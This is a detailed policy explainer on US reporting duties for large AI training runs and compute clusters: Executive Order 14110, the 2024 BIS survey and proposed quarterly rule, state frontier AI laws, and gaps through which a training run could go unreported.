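# Reporting duties for large AI training runs and compute clusters in the United States

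## What a training-run reporting duty is and what it is asked to reveal

A training-run reporting duty requires an AI developer to tell a public authority that it is training a large AI model or plans to. Related duties apply to owners of computing clusters (sets of machines joined by fast networking so they can train one model together) and to cloud companies that rent out such machines. In the United States, these duties began with the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in which President Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports on "ongoing or planned activities" in the training of powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Several states have since passed their own laws. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

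Most product regulation covers things that companies sell. But a developer can make heavy use of an AI model before anyone outside the company has access to it, by having it write software and run experiments that help build a better model. A government that waits for a release may learn of such a model late or never. So the test for any of these reporting duties is whether the reports would reveal an organization that was quietly training or improving its own AI systems.

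### Training and later training

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. Training is the process that sets these numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes it as repeated exposure to data, during which the model learns by adapting its parameters. A language model trains on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and software measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Running a finished model, as when someone asks a chatbot a question, produces an output without changing the weights.

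The first and largest training run, over trillions of tokens, is called pretraining. Developers then train the same model further. Fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to typical requests. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring procedure rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Distillation transfers ability from one model to another. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, New York's law as the governor first signed it defines distillation as a developer using a frontier model, or its output, to train a smaller model with similar or equivalent capabilities.

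These later steps can add a lot of ability with little computing. Heim and Koessler reported in May 2024 that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much computing as pretraining. They also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. They concluded from this that regulators should measure only pretraining, because developers fine-tune a model many times and measuring every version would be a heavy burden. California's lawmakers instead chose a cumulative count that includes later fine-tuning and modifications, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. California's approach is better if the aim is to notice improvements that a pretraining count would miss. The 1% figure also predates the long reinforcement-learning runs behind current reasoning models, so it isn't safe to assume that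 later training still uses a negligible share of computing.

### Why lawmakers count operations

An operation is one arithmetic step that a chip performs, and training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Most US reporting duties begin at 10^26 operations, or 100 septillion.

This measure is useful because a developer can estimate the total number of operations before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data. Heim and Koessler point out that companies do so anyway, since they have to budget for tens of thousands of chips. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, so a duty that began at some level of capability would begin after much or all of the training was over, too late for a notice that training is under way. Counting operations also helps enforcement, because a cloud company can measure its customer's use of computing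 without seeing the model or the data.

For language models the standard estimate is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The estimate that training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token goes back at least to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains where the 6 comes from. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, another 4. Running a finished model needs only the forward pass, so it takes about a third as many operations per token.

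Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3.6 × 10^13), or about 1.7 × 10^24, which is the value *UberWeb* (2026) lists and is under 2% of the 10^26 threshold. A model trained on the same data would need roughly 460 billion parameters to reach the threshold. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count in the formula. *UberWeb* lists Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters in total but 13 billion active, at 1.3 × 10^24, less than the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

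Reinforcement learning complicates the count because the model spends much of its time producing practice attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate the attempts, another for a reference model that processes them, and then the usual training computation. Each forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter for each practice token and training takes 6, for a total of 10. A regulator who treated the two forward passes as use of a model rather than training would leave out 4 of those 10 operations. The 2023 order covered any model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, which leaves open whether those 4 belong in the count.

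Outsiders can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method guide to a public database of AI models, multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice, typically 30–50% in large runs. The estimates are rough when a developer publishes neither the model's design nor the hardware used. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 falls in a class whose 90% range extends a factor of 31 in either direction. An error that large could put a model well above or well below a legal threshold, which is a good reason to require developers to report the figure themselves.

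Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to mean smaller prediction errors, smaller errors tend to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean more risk, but they concede that each link is loose. They defend compute only as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

### The parts of a reporting duty

Every reporting duty of this type, whatever its legal form, has to settle the same eight matters, and a gap in any of them can let a training run go unreported.

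| Part | What it settles | How quiet training can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Covered party | Who must file | A revenue floor exempts a young laboratory with rich investors and few sales |
| Trigger | The event or quantity that starts the duty | A run just below the line starts nothing |
| Content | What the form asks | A truthful filer leaves out whatever the form omits |
| Timing | When filings fall due, and how often | A yearly filing may arrive when the model has been at work inside the firm for months |
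| Recipient | Which office reads the filing | An office without technical staff may miss an implausible answer |
| Confidentiality | Who else may see it | Researchers and rivals cannot spot an omission in a filing they never see |
| Verification | How the office checks it | Without inspections or a second source, the office knows only what the filer wrote |
| Penalty | What follows a missing or false filing | A fine smaller than the value of secrecy becomes a business expense |

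Some of these choices conflict. Developers will write more freely in a confidential filing, but outside readers then can't notice that something is missing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts that drawback in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), its plan for a federal law under which developers would file confidentially and the government would publish only a yearly aggregate report.

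The reporting section of the 2023 order did not create inspections to verify what developers reported. It did require owners of large clusters to report the location and total computing power of each one, and an agency could have compared those reports with the developers' own. The comparison is much less useful where the developer owns the cluster, because the same company writes both reports.

People use "reporting" for documents with very different uses. A training notice announces that a run is planned or under way, while a safety report describes the tests and precautions for a model that already exists, usually one that its developer is releasing. California's law mostly produces safety reports. Under that law, large developers also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months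 or on another reasonable schedule, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. These summaries can cover models the public has never seen, but they need not mention a new training run. New York has added something closer to a registration. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a large developer must file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's identity, contact details and, for closely held firms, ownership, but no information about what the company is training.

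### Four test situations

Four invented cases show where a given duty works and where it fails. The numbers are illustrative.

*The unreported large run.* A firm trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens in its own data center and files nothing. The formula gives 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the firm is breaking the law if a training-notice duty applies at 10^26 operations. Enforcement depends on whether anyone would find out about the run, because even a well-drafted form doesn't help if the firm never fills it in.

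Suppose a firm has a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to pretrain, which is below the threshold of 10^26. Over the next year it puts the model through twelve rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at 3 × 10^24 operations each. No single round comes near the threshold. The model crosses it in the seventh round under a cumulative count like California's, but never does under the pretraining-only count that Heim and Koessler recommended. If the firm also distills the improved model into a new one, someone has to decide whether the new model's count starts from zero.

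*The rented or scattered run.* An organization with no large cluster of its own rents machines at four sites from four companies and trains one model across all of them, again with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. As a developer, it is in the same position as the firm with the unreported large run, but the other parties who might notice the run are different. The 2023 order's interim definition of a reportable cluster required machines in a single data center with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, so four sites at half that size would each have fallen outside it. The reports the order planned to require from cloud companies had the same single-site condition and covered only foreign customers.

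*The AI-led research program.* A firm files every report accurately and on time. Over the same year, its AI systems go from helping researchers to choosing and carrying out most of the experiments, while a few people look over the results. The filings don't mention this change because no form requires it. ARI proposes that firms make quarterly disclosures about the automation of AI research and report any material change within four business days. The plan was still a proposal when DiMolfetta (2026) reported on it in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on October 26, 2026. This may be the hardest of the four cases for existing law, because the firm has broken no reporting rule and an investigator who checked its filings would find them in order.

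### The duties and proposals by date

- October 30, 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, with reports on large training runs and clusters.
- January 2024: the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers' large training runs.
- September 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that administers export controls, proposed quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners.
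- September 29, 2025: California enacted SB 53, most of which took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review.
- December 19, 2025: New York's governor approved the RAISE Act, on condition of amendments that Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* describes; she signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as its effective date.
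- June 25, 2026: a House member introduced a bill on reporting models' dangerous capabilities, the subject of PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).
- By August 2026: three states had frontier statutes, by ARI's count; the third is Illinois, whose law adds outside audits.
- August 2026: ARI published its plan for confidential filings on AI-led research.
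- September 17, 2026: eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported.
- September 29, 2026: six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and audits, which Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) classes as voluntary; its oversight committee is to meet by January 31, 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).
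- October 16, 2026: Politico reported that Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill with independent evaluation of frontier developers.

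## The 2023 executive order and the first mandatory survey of AI companies

The earliest of these duties come from Executive Order 14110. In section 4.2(a), President Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing certain AI models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. Section 4.2(b) sets the thresholds. Most of the order instructs federal agencies, and *The AI Executive Order*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes these reports as an unusual case of an order reaching private companies. The reporting provision was still an instruction to the Secretary, so companies did not have to report anything until Commerce acted.

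### What developers and cluster owners had to report

The first duty covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" dual-use foundation models. The order defines such a model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from the data itself, without human labels). It has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples are helping non-experts make or obtain weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still counts if its developer adds safeguards meant to block users' access to these abilities.

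These companies had to give the government information "on an ongoing basis" about

- any ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing or producing such models, with the physical and cybersecurity protections around the training process;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior, and what the company had done in response.

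The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance for red-team tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. This requirement was weak because it covered only "any red-team testing that the company has conducted," so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

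The duty did not depend on release, so a company that trained a model only for its own engineers would have owed the same information as one about to launch a product. In this respect, the duty went further than the mandate for "all future commercial AI models in the US" that a White House spokesperson described to MIT Technology Review, as quoted by Morrison Foerster. Covering unreleased models may be the order's best feature for finding training runs that companies haven't made public.

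The second duty applied more broadly, to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster. They had to report its existence, location and total computing power, but not who was using it or what for. From these reports alone, an official could not have told whether a cluster was training a model or answering customers' questions.

### The interim thresholds

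Biden left the technical conditions for both duties to Commerce, which was to set and regularly update them after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. In the interim, the order set the threshold at 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. Morrison Foerster compares these thresholds with the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took 3.14 × 10^23 operations to train. The general threshold is about 318 times that amount, and the biological threshold is about a third of it.

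These thresholds fit awkwardly with the definition of a dual-use foundation model, which depends on what a model can do. Morrison Foerster thinks the likely explanation is that any model above either threshold automatically counts as dual-use. That reading is sensible for general models but harder to accept for biological ones. By the standard formula, training a model with 5 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens of genetic data takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is above the threshold for biological models. But the model has too few parameters to meet the definition, and its data are hardly broad, so its developer would have had a respectable legal argument for not reporting it.

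A smaller problem is that the interim threshold is written in the past tense. It applies to a model that "was trained" with more than the stated compute, while the reporting duty also covers planned training. Presumably a company was meant to apply the threshold to its own forecast. That is workable, but the order has no rule for a forecast that turns out wrong.

The cluster definition has three parts, and a cluster had to meet all of them:

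- its machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter";
- links faster than 100 gigabits per second had to connect them "transitively," meaning that data can travel between any two machines over fast links, through other machines if necessary;
- its theoretical top speed for training AI had to reach 10^20 operations per second.

Under the first part, two halves of one training system in neighboring data centers would count separately, no matter how fast the cable between them is.

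Morrison Foerster equates the third part to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 1,979 trillion operations per second. That speed assumes a mode called sparsity, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero and which ordinary training generally can't use. Without sparsity an H100 is half as fast, so reaching the threshold takes about 100,000 chips. The order doesn't specify which speed to count, but Commerce's 2024 proposal did. The proposal also dropped the single-data-center condition.

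Under either count, the reporting threshold for clusters was high compared with the one for models. A cluster with a top speed of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed, completes 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A cluster half that size needs 58 days. A developer could therefore finish a reportable training run in two months on a cluster that nobody had to report, and an official comparing the two sets of reports would have found nothing missing. Morrison Foerster expected the order to give some companies an incentive to build just below the thresholds, as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below export-control limits.

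### The powers behind the order

A president can impose duties on private companies only with authority from the Constitution or Congress. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 after the Korean War began, particularly section 705. The section's current text, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," require people to write reports and keep records, inspect their books, premises and property, and take their sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this includes information for studies of how well US industry can support the national defense.

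The limits on this power are fairly light. Someone with proper authority must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must check that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. A witness under subpoena may bring a lawyer. If a person refuses to obey a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish disobedience of that order as contempt. Anyone who willfully fails to do what section 705 or its regulations require faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

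The fine is trivial compared with the cost of 50,000 advanced chips. The prison term is a more serious threat to an executive who has to sign the answers, but it requires a conviction for willful failure.

Section 705 also bars officials from disclosing information that a company submits and asks to keep confidential, unless the President finds that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum fine and prison term as a company officer who willfully refuses to answer.

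Presidents have delegated these powers to Commerce, which passed them on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The final rule for BIS's survey procedure appeared in the Federal Register in 2015, years before the AI order. Under its posted rules for survey recipients, BIS treats every answer as confidential, whether or not the company asks. Recipients must answer in full, even if they have signed a private non-disclosure agreement, and can't give totals where BIS wants specifics.

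These rules could miss a large training run in two ways. The duty to answer falls on a person "who receives a survey," and BIS sends surveys to organizations that the government has already identified as part of the industry, so a laboratory that the government hasn't noticed breaks no rule by staying silent. BIS may also exempt an organization that has been in business for less than a year, and a well-funded new company could rent chips and complete a large run in that time. Section 705 also lets the President require reports "by regulation" from everyone who meets a description. BIS started with a survey, then proposed a regulation of this kind in September 2024, with quarterly reports.

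### Did the statute reach this far?

Critics objected that Biden had used a law about defense supplies to regulate AI. Mehra (2025) makes this argument in the most detail in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. The Act's main tools let a president prioritize defense contracts, expand production of essential goods and arrange cooperation among manufacturers. Past presidents used it for military supplies, energy projects and, during the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccines and ventilators. Mehra argues that AI was not in short supply and that the order's thresholds and disclosures look more like groundwork for future regulation.

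Mehra concedes that section 705 is broadly worded but argues that it gives the President discretion only for "the enforcement or the administration" of the Act, so each demand for information must serve the Act's purpose of securing supplies for national defense. She borrows a test from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court reviewed an order President Clinton had issued under a government purchasing law. The court looked for a clear connection between the order and the law's purposes. She also thinks courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress granted a power of great economic or political importance without saying so clearly.

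Part of this argument doesn't apply to section 4.2. Mehra quotes passages on fraud, bias, job losses and the labeling of AI content to show that the order pursued vague social aims, but those passages come from the order's opening statement of purpose and principles. The definition that section 4.2 relies on concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, which are much closer to defense. The 2003 sentence on industry studies also doesn't mention a shortage or an emergency.

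The government replied most fully in the Federal Register (2024), when BIS proposed quarterly reports. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to remain competitive. The government therefore had to know how many US companies were developing such models or had the hardware to do so, in case it needed to stimulate development. It also needed test results to judge whether a model was reliable enough for defense work, and security details to judge whether an enemy could disable or manipulate it. BIS added that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries who used these models. The law firm Skadden (2024) also accepted that BIS has authority under the Act to conduct industry surveys.

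This reply is convincing for questions about the number of developers, the location of clusters and the protection of weights, which are ordinary in a study of an industry. It is less convincing for tests of whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. BIS could connect those results to defense planning, but a regulator checking whether a product was safe would ask for them too. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo strengthened the critics' case in January 2024 when she said that companies would share "the safety data—so we can review it," as quoted in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*.

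Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, objected to Raimondo at a June 2024 budget hearing that Congress meant the Act for wartime procurement. She cited other uses of the Act, such as for semiconductors, according to *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group on Obernolte's side. The semiconductor comparison only partly supports her. In 2021, during a chip shortage that had idled car factories, Commerce sent chip companies a voluntary questionnaire, and Fortune (2021) reported her warning that she might invoke the Act if they didn't respond. That shortage was the kind of supply crisis Mehra has in mind. A better precedent is a mandatory section 705 survey that the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on how far US industries such as telecommunications and medical devices relied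 on Chinese-made chips of older designs. The bureau didn't need a shortage to justify the survey.

Disputes over how far the Defense Production Act reaches don't follow party lines. After reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic, two Democratic senators objected. Their statement, published by the Senate Banking Committee as *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, argues that Congress passed the Act to mobilize resources in emergencies. But forcing a company to change its terms is a far more coercive use of the Act than asking it questions, and someone could consistently reject the first and accept the second.

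### The survey of January 26, 2024

BIS sent out its survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. The only official description is a short one in its September 2024 proposal, where BIS wrote that it had collected information under section 4.2(a) through a mandatory survey of companies "identified as developing" potential dual-use models or as having plans to do so.

Raimondo spoke about the survey the same day at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She said that companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model." Her description was much broader than the order, which applied only above certain thresholds. It also went beyond what a single survey could achieve, since a survey collects facts and plans at one point in time. If a company answered truthfully in February and changed its plans in April, it would have to report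 the change only if the government sent another request or adopted a standing rule.

Commerce never published the list of recipients. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to disclose future large models, and the Stanford Emerging Technology Review named OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Both lists described whom the order would affect, so neither shows who received a letter. It is also unclear whether BIS wrote to companies that owned large clusters but developed no models. BIS's own description mentions only developers, while a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, describes responses from "major AI developers and compute providers." Both descriptions can be right, since Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop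 models and also provide compute.

Summaries of the questions differ too. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) lists computing power, safety tests and the ownership of training data. Section 4.2(a) of the order covers the ownership of model weights but doesn't mention training data, so the summary may be wrong, or BIS may have asked for more than the order required.

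Some companies answered, because BIS referred in September to those that had completed the survey. Commerce published none of the answers and no study based on them. In its proposal, BIS did not say how many companies had replied, whether any had refused, or whether it had checked any answers against other evidence. The closest it came to reporting a result was an estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. That range is strangely wide for an agency that had surveyed the industry less than eight months earlier. Confidentiality may explain it, since an exact count of so small a group could reveal its members.

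BIS also remarked that the compute threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use." Similarly, when the order came out, a Biden administration official said the threshold would miss existing models but probably catch the next generation, according to a Time report cited by Morrison Foerster. The most valuable survey answers in early 2024 would therefore have been about companies' plans. The public has no way to find out whether any company disclosed a large run that outsiders didn't know about.

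### Revocation and the four test situations

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before Commerce had finalized its proposed rule on quarterly reports. The revocation ended the instruction to collect ongoing reports but left the general survey procedure in place. In July 2026, the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, listed that procedure with no section on AI.

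While it lasted, the order would have dealt best with the unreported large run. The run was plainly above the threshold, and the firm's plans were reportable even if it never released the model. But the firm was at legal risk only if BIS had sent it a survey, and a firm that began planning after it had answered could have said nothing until BIS asked again. The order is better read as counting all the compute that went into a model, which would eventually put the series of small improvements over the threshold. However, it has no explicit rule on adding up rounds, and a firm could have argued for counting each one separately. The developer of the rented or scattered run owed the same information as any other, but neither the cluster duty nor the order's plan for reports on foreign cloud customers would have covered the run. If the developer had stayed silent, BIS would have had no second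 report from which to learn of the run. The AI-led research program would probably have gone unseen. The order's phrase "activities related to training, developing, or producing" models is broad enough that BIS could have asked who or what was running the experiments, but the order didn't require that question. A firm could have described its training plans, weights and red-team results accurately without mentioning that AI systems were doing most of the research.

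## The 2024 Commerce Department proposed rule on quarterly reports

BIS sent its January 2024 survey only to companies it had already identified. On September 11, 2024, it proposed a standing rule under which developers and cluster owners would have to report every quarter without being asked. The rule would have added section 702.7 to title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, alongside the existing survey procedure, and the public had until October 11 to comment. BIS never put the rule into force. The proposal is still worth studying because it turned the executive order's broad instruction into dates, deadlines and definitions, and only those details show several ways a training run could go unreported.

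### One company's year

Under the text in the Federal Register, the duty to report applies to two "applicable activities", which are conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above a certain speed. Anyone who does either, or plans to within six months, must email BIS on the next quarterly date (April 15, July 15, October 15 or January 15). The email only has to identify the activity. BIS then sends questions, and the answers contain the substance of the report.

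Suppose the rule were in force and a fictional company, Larkspur, decided in March to start training a model in August using 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Date | What happens | What Larkspur owes next |
|---|---|---|
| April 15 | Larkspur emails BIS about the August run, since the notice covers plans up to October 15 | Nothing until BIS sends questions, for which the rule sets no deadline |
| April 25 | BIS sends its questions | Answers within 30 days, by May 25 |
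| June 3 | BIS tells Larkspur that its answers are incomplete | Corrected answers within 14 days, by June 17 |
| June 20 | BIS asks Larkspur to clarify one answer | A reply within 7 days, by June 27, unless it requests an extension |
| July 15 | Larkspur sends its second notice, covering plans up to January 15 | Answers to any new questions within 30 days |
| August 1 | The run begins | Nothing until the next quarterly date |
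| October 15 | Larkspur sends its third notice, with the run under way | Answers to any new questions within 30 days |
| November 20 | The run ends | Nothing until the next quarterly date |
| January 15 | Larkspur sends its fourth notice, for the quarter in which the run ended | Answers to any new questions within 30 days |

If Larkspur then does nothing else above the thresholds, it must email an "affirmation of no applicable activities" on each of the next seven quarterly dates, from April 15 through October 15 of the following year. After that, it doesn't have to file again until it has something to report. Companies that had answered the January 2024 survey in full would not have had to repeat their answers, but they would have had to report any changes since then.

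The affirmations are useful because a company that has filed once can't hide a later run just by staying silent. It would have to send BIS a false statement, which is a bigger step than missing a deadline and leaves a record. But only companies that have already filed owe affirmations, so if a company has never filed, BIS can't tell whether it has nothing to report or is hiding a run. In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote more loosely that covered persons with nothing to report would affirm that fact each quarter. Taken literally, that would require a quarterly email from every US citizen, so BIS surely intended the narrower wording of the rule itself.

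The quarterly schedule also delays reports of decisions made just after a filing date. If Larkspur decides on April 16 to start a second large run four days later, it does not have to report the run until July 15. If BIS then takes ten days to send questions and Larkspur uses its full 30 days to answer, the answers arrive on August 24, more than four months after the run began. The run may well be over by then.

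To close this gap, MIRI (2024), a Berkeley research nonprofit concerned with AI that surpasses human intelligence, asked BIS to require prompt notice of any unplanned run above the threshold, for example within one business week. Otherwise, it warned, laboratories might have an incentive to start risky runs right after filing. It also wanted the interval between reports to follow the typical length of large training runs, and to shrink if AI systems became capable of doing AI research. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit focused on AI risk, proposed a one-week deadline for reporting dangerous capabilities that a developer had not expected.

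### The questions BIS could ask

The rule required BIS's questions to address four topics. Three come from the order: training activities and their protection, the ownership and protection of model weights, and red-team results. The fourth covers other information on the safety and reliability of models, or on "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security." BIS listed this fourth topic as one of the order's requirements, but section 4.2(a) of the order contains only the other three.

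BIS could also ask about matters outside the four topics. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, points out that the questions and the uses of the answers could change as AI capabilities advanced. Earlier surveys had each aimed at a single snapshot of an industry. This flexibility would have helped BIS notice quiet improvements, since it could have asked about a new training method as soon as it heard of one. It also meant that companies couldn't know in advance what they would have to disclose. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, therefore asked BIS to develop a standard questionnaire through an open consultation and to consult again before changing it.

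None of the four topics covers a cluster's location or total computing power, although the order had required Commerce to collect both. BIS could still have asked for these facts, but cluster owners would not have learned from the rule that they had to provide them. MIRI proposed a fifth topic on clusters' location, capabilities, usage and security. Owners would state what share of a cluster's work was training and what share was running finished models. They would also identify large customers below the reporting threshold, in case those customers were splitting up their work to avoid it. BIS would have learned from these answers what a cluster was being used for, which neither the order nor the proposed rule required anyone to report.

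The four topics also leave out some of the red-team results that BIS said it needed. In the introduction, BIS repeated the order's list of dangers on which companies must report any test results, from biological weapons to "the possibility for self-replication or propagation." The rule itself mentions only "relevant AI red-team testing." METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, suggested moving the list into the rule in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024). This change would have mattered if a company had tested for self-replication but decided that the test wasn't "relevant."

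METR pointed out a second error in the same passage. BIS asked what companies had done "to improve performance on these red-team tests," but on a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a higher score means the model is more dangerous.

MIRI and METR also suggested questions about AI systems that speed up AI research. MIRI wanted companies to describe how they were using models to accelerate their own research and development. It placed this question under BIS's first topic, activities related to developing models, so BIS could have asked it without changing the rule. METR suggested collecting models' scores on machine-learning engineering tasks and internal surveys of how much employees expected AI progress to speed up over the next year. The surveys would have taken little effort to collect, and staff might notice a change in how research was being done well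 before it appeared in a training notice.

SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, was more worried about questions that BIS had already asked. Its comment gives a rare look at the January 2024 survey. SIIA mentions general performance benchmarks and questions on model evaluations, and implies that BIS had asked about "pauses" in development and the role of outside evaluators. It wanted companies to have more room to explain their answers, for instance to say that outside evaluators usually give advice and can't declare a model fit for release. The request is fair, although free-form answers are harder to compare across companies.

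### What the definitions cover

The rule defines training more clearly than the order does, as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power," and explicitly includes fine-tuning methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Generating practice attempts during reinforcement learning is part of how a model learns, so a developer would find it hard to leave those operations out of its count. A note to the rule also counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which removes a possible factor-of-two disagreement.

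But the threshold applies to "any AI model training run using more than 10^26" operations, whereas the order applied to a model trained with more than that amount. In the series of small improvements, the model's total passes 10^26 after several rounds of later training, but no single run does, so on the most natural reading the firm never has to report it. BIS described the threshold as the one in the order, so it may not have meant to change anything. An official could have argued that the whole year was one "process," but the firm would have had the easier argument, because its rounds had separate start dates and data. BIS could have avoided the dispute by counting all the computing used to train a model toward the threshold, including earlier training of the same weights.

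CCIA also complained that the definition of a training run was unclear, but it wanted BIS to list activities that companies would not have to report. Depending on its contents, such a list could have made it easier for companies to improve a model without reporting the work. Both CCIA and SIIA asked for a consistent way to count operations and recommended principles published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A shared method would help BIS compare reports and leave companies less room to choose a count that kept them under the threshold.

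Unlike the order, the proposed rule would not require a company to decide whether its model is a dual-use foundation model before notifying BIS, because the trigger covers any AI model. Most of the required questions still concern dual-use models only, so the developer of a very large weather model might have notified BIS and then had few questions to answer. The rule omits the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, which BIS planned to cover in a separate survey.

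The proposed rule raises the minimum speed of the links between a cluster's machines from the order's 100 gigabits per second to 300, which exempts some clusters from reporting. It also drops the requirement that the machines sit in one data center, so machines at several sites can count together if the links between them are fast enough. The links must still be "data center networking," though, and an owner could argue that a long-distance cable between two cities doesn't qualify. BIS gave no reason for either change. Chaudhry, who wanted a national registry of large groups of advanced chips, recommended using the order's definition for it, which would have restored the single-site condition. Chaudhry also suggested that a computing speed of 10^19 operations per second, a tenth of the order's threshold, might suit the registry better, because a cluster of about that size can complete a reportable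 run within a quarter.

The words "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" cause two further problems. First, all three describe events, so a company that simply continues to own a cluster doesn't seem to be doing any of them. BIS's introduction suggests otherwise, since it has companies filing for as long as they continue to meet the reporting requirements. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster that had appeared in its earlier reports. CCIA wanted companies to have to confirm only that such a cluster was still operating, which seems sensible. The second, harder problem is a cluster that existed before the rule. If its owner had never received the survey, the wording doesn't make clear when to file.

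The other problem is that when a customer rents machines in a cluster by the hour, nobody has to tell BIS that the customer is using that cluster. A company that leases a whole data center for five years has arguably come into possession of the cluster, but an hourly customer probably hasn't, since the cloud company still holds the machines. Both kinds of renter have to report a training run above 10^26 operations, but BIS has nothing to compare the hourly customer's report with. BIS also included a definition of "knowledge," borrowed from its export-control regulations, but never used the word. The definition may be left over from a draft that dealt with what companies knew about their customers, though that is a guess.

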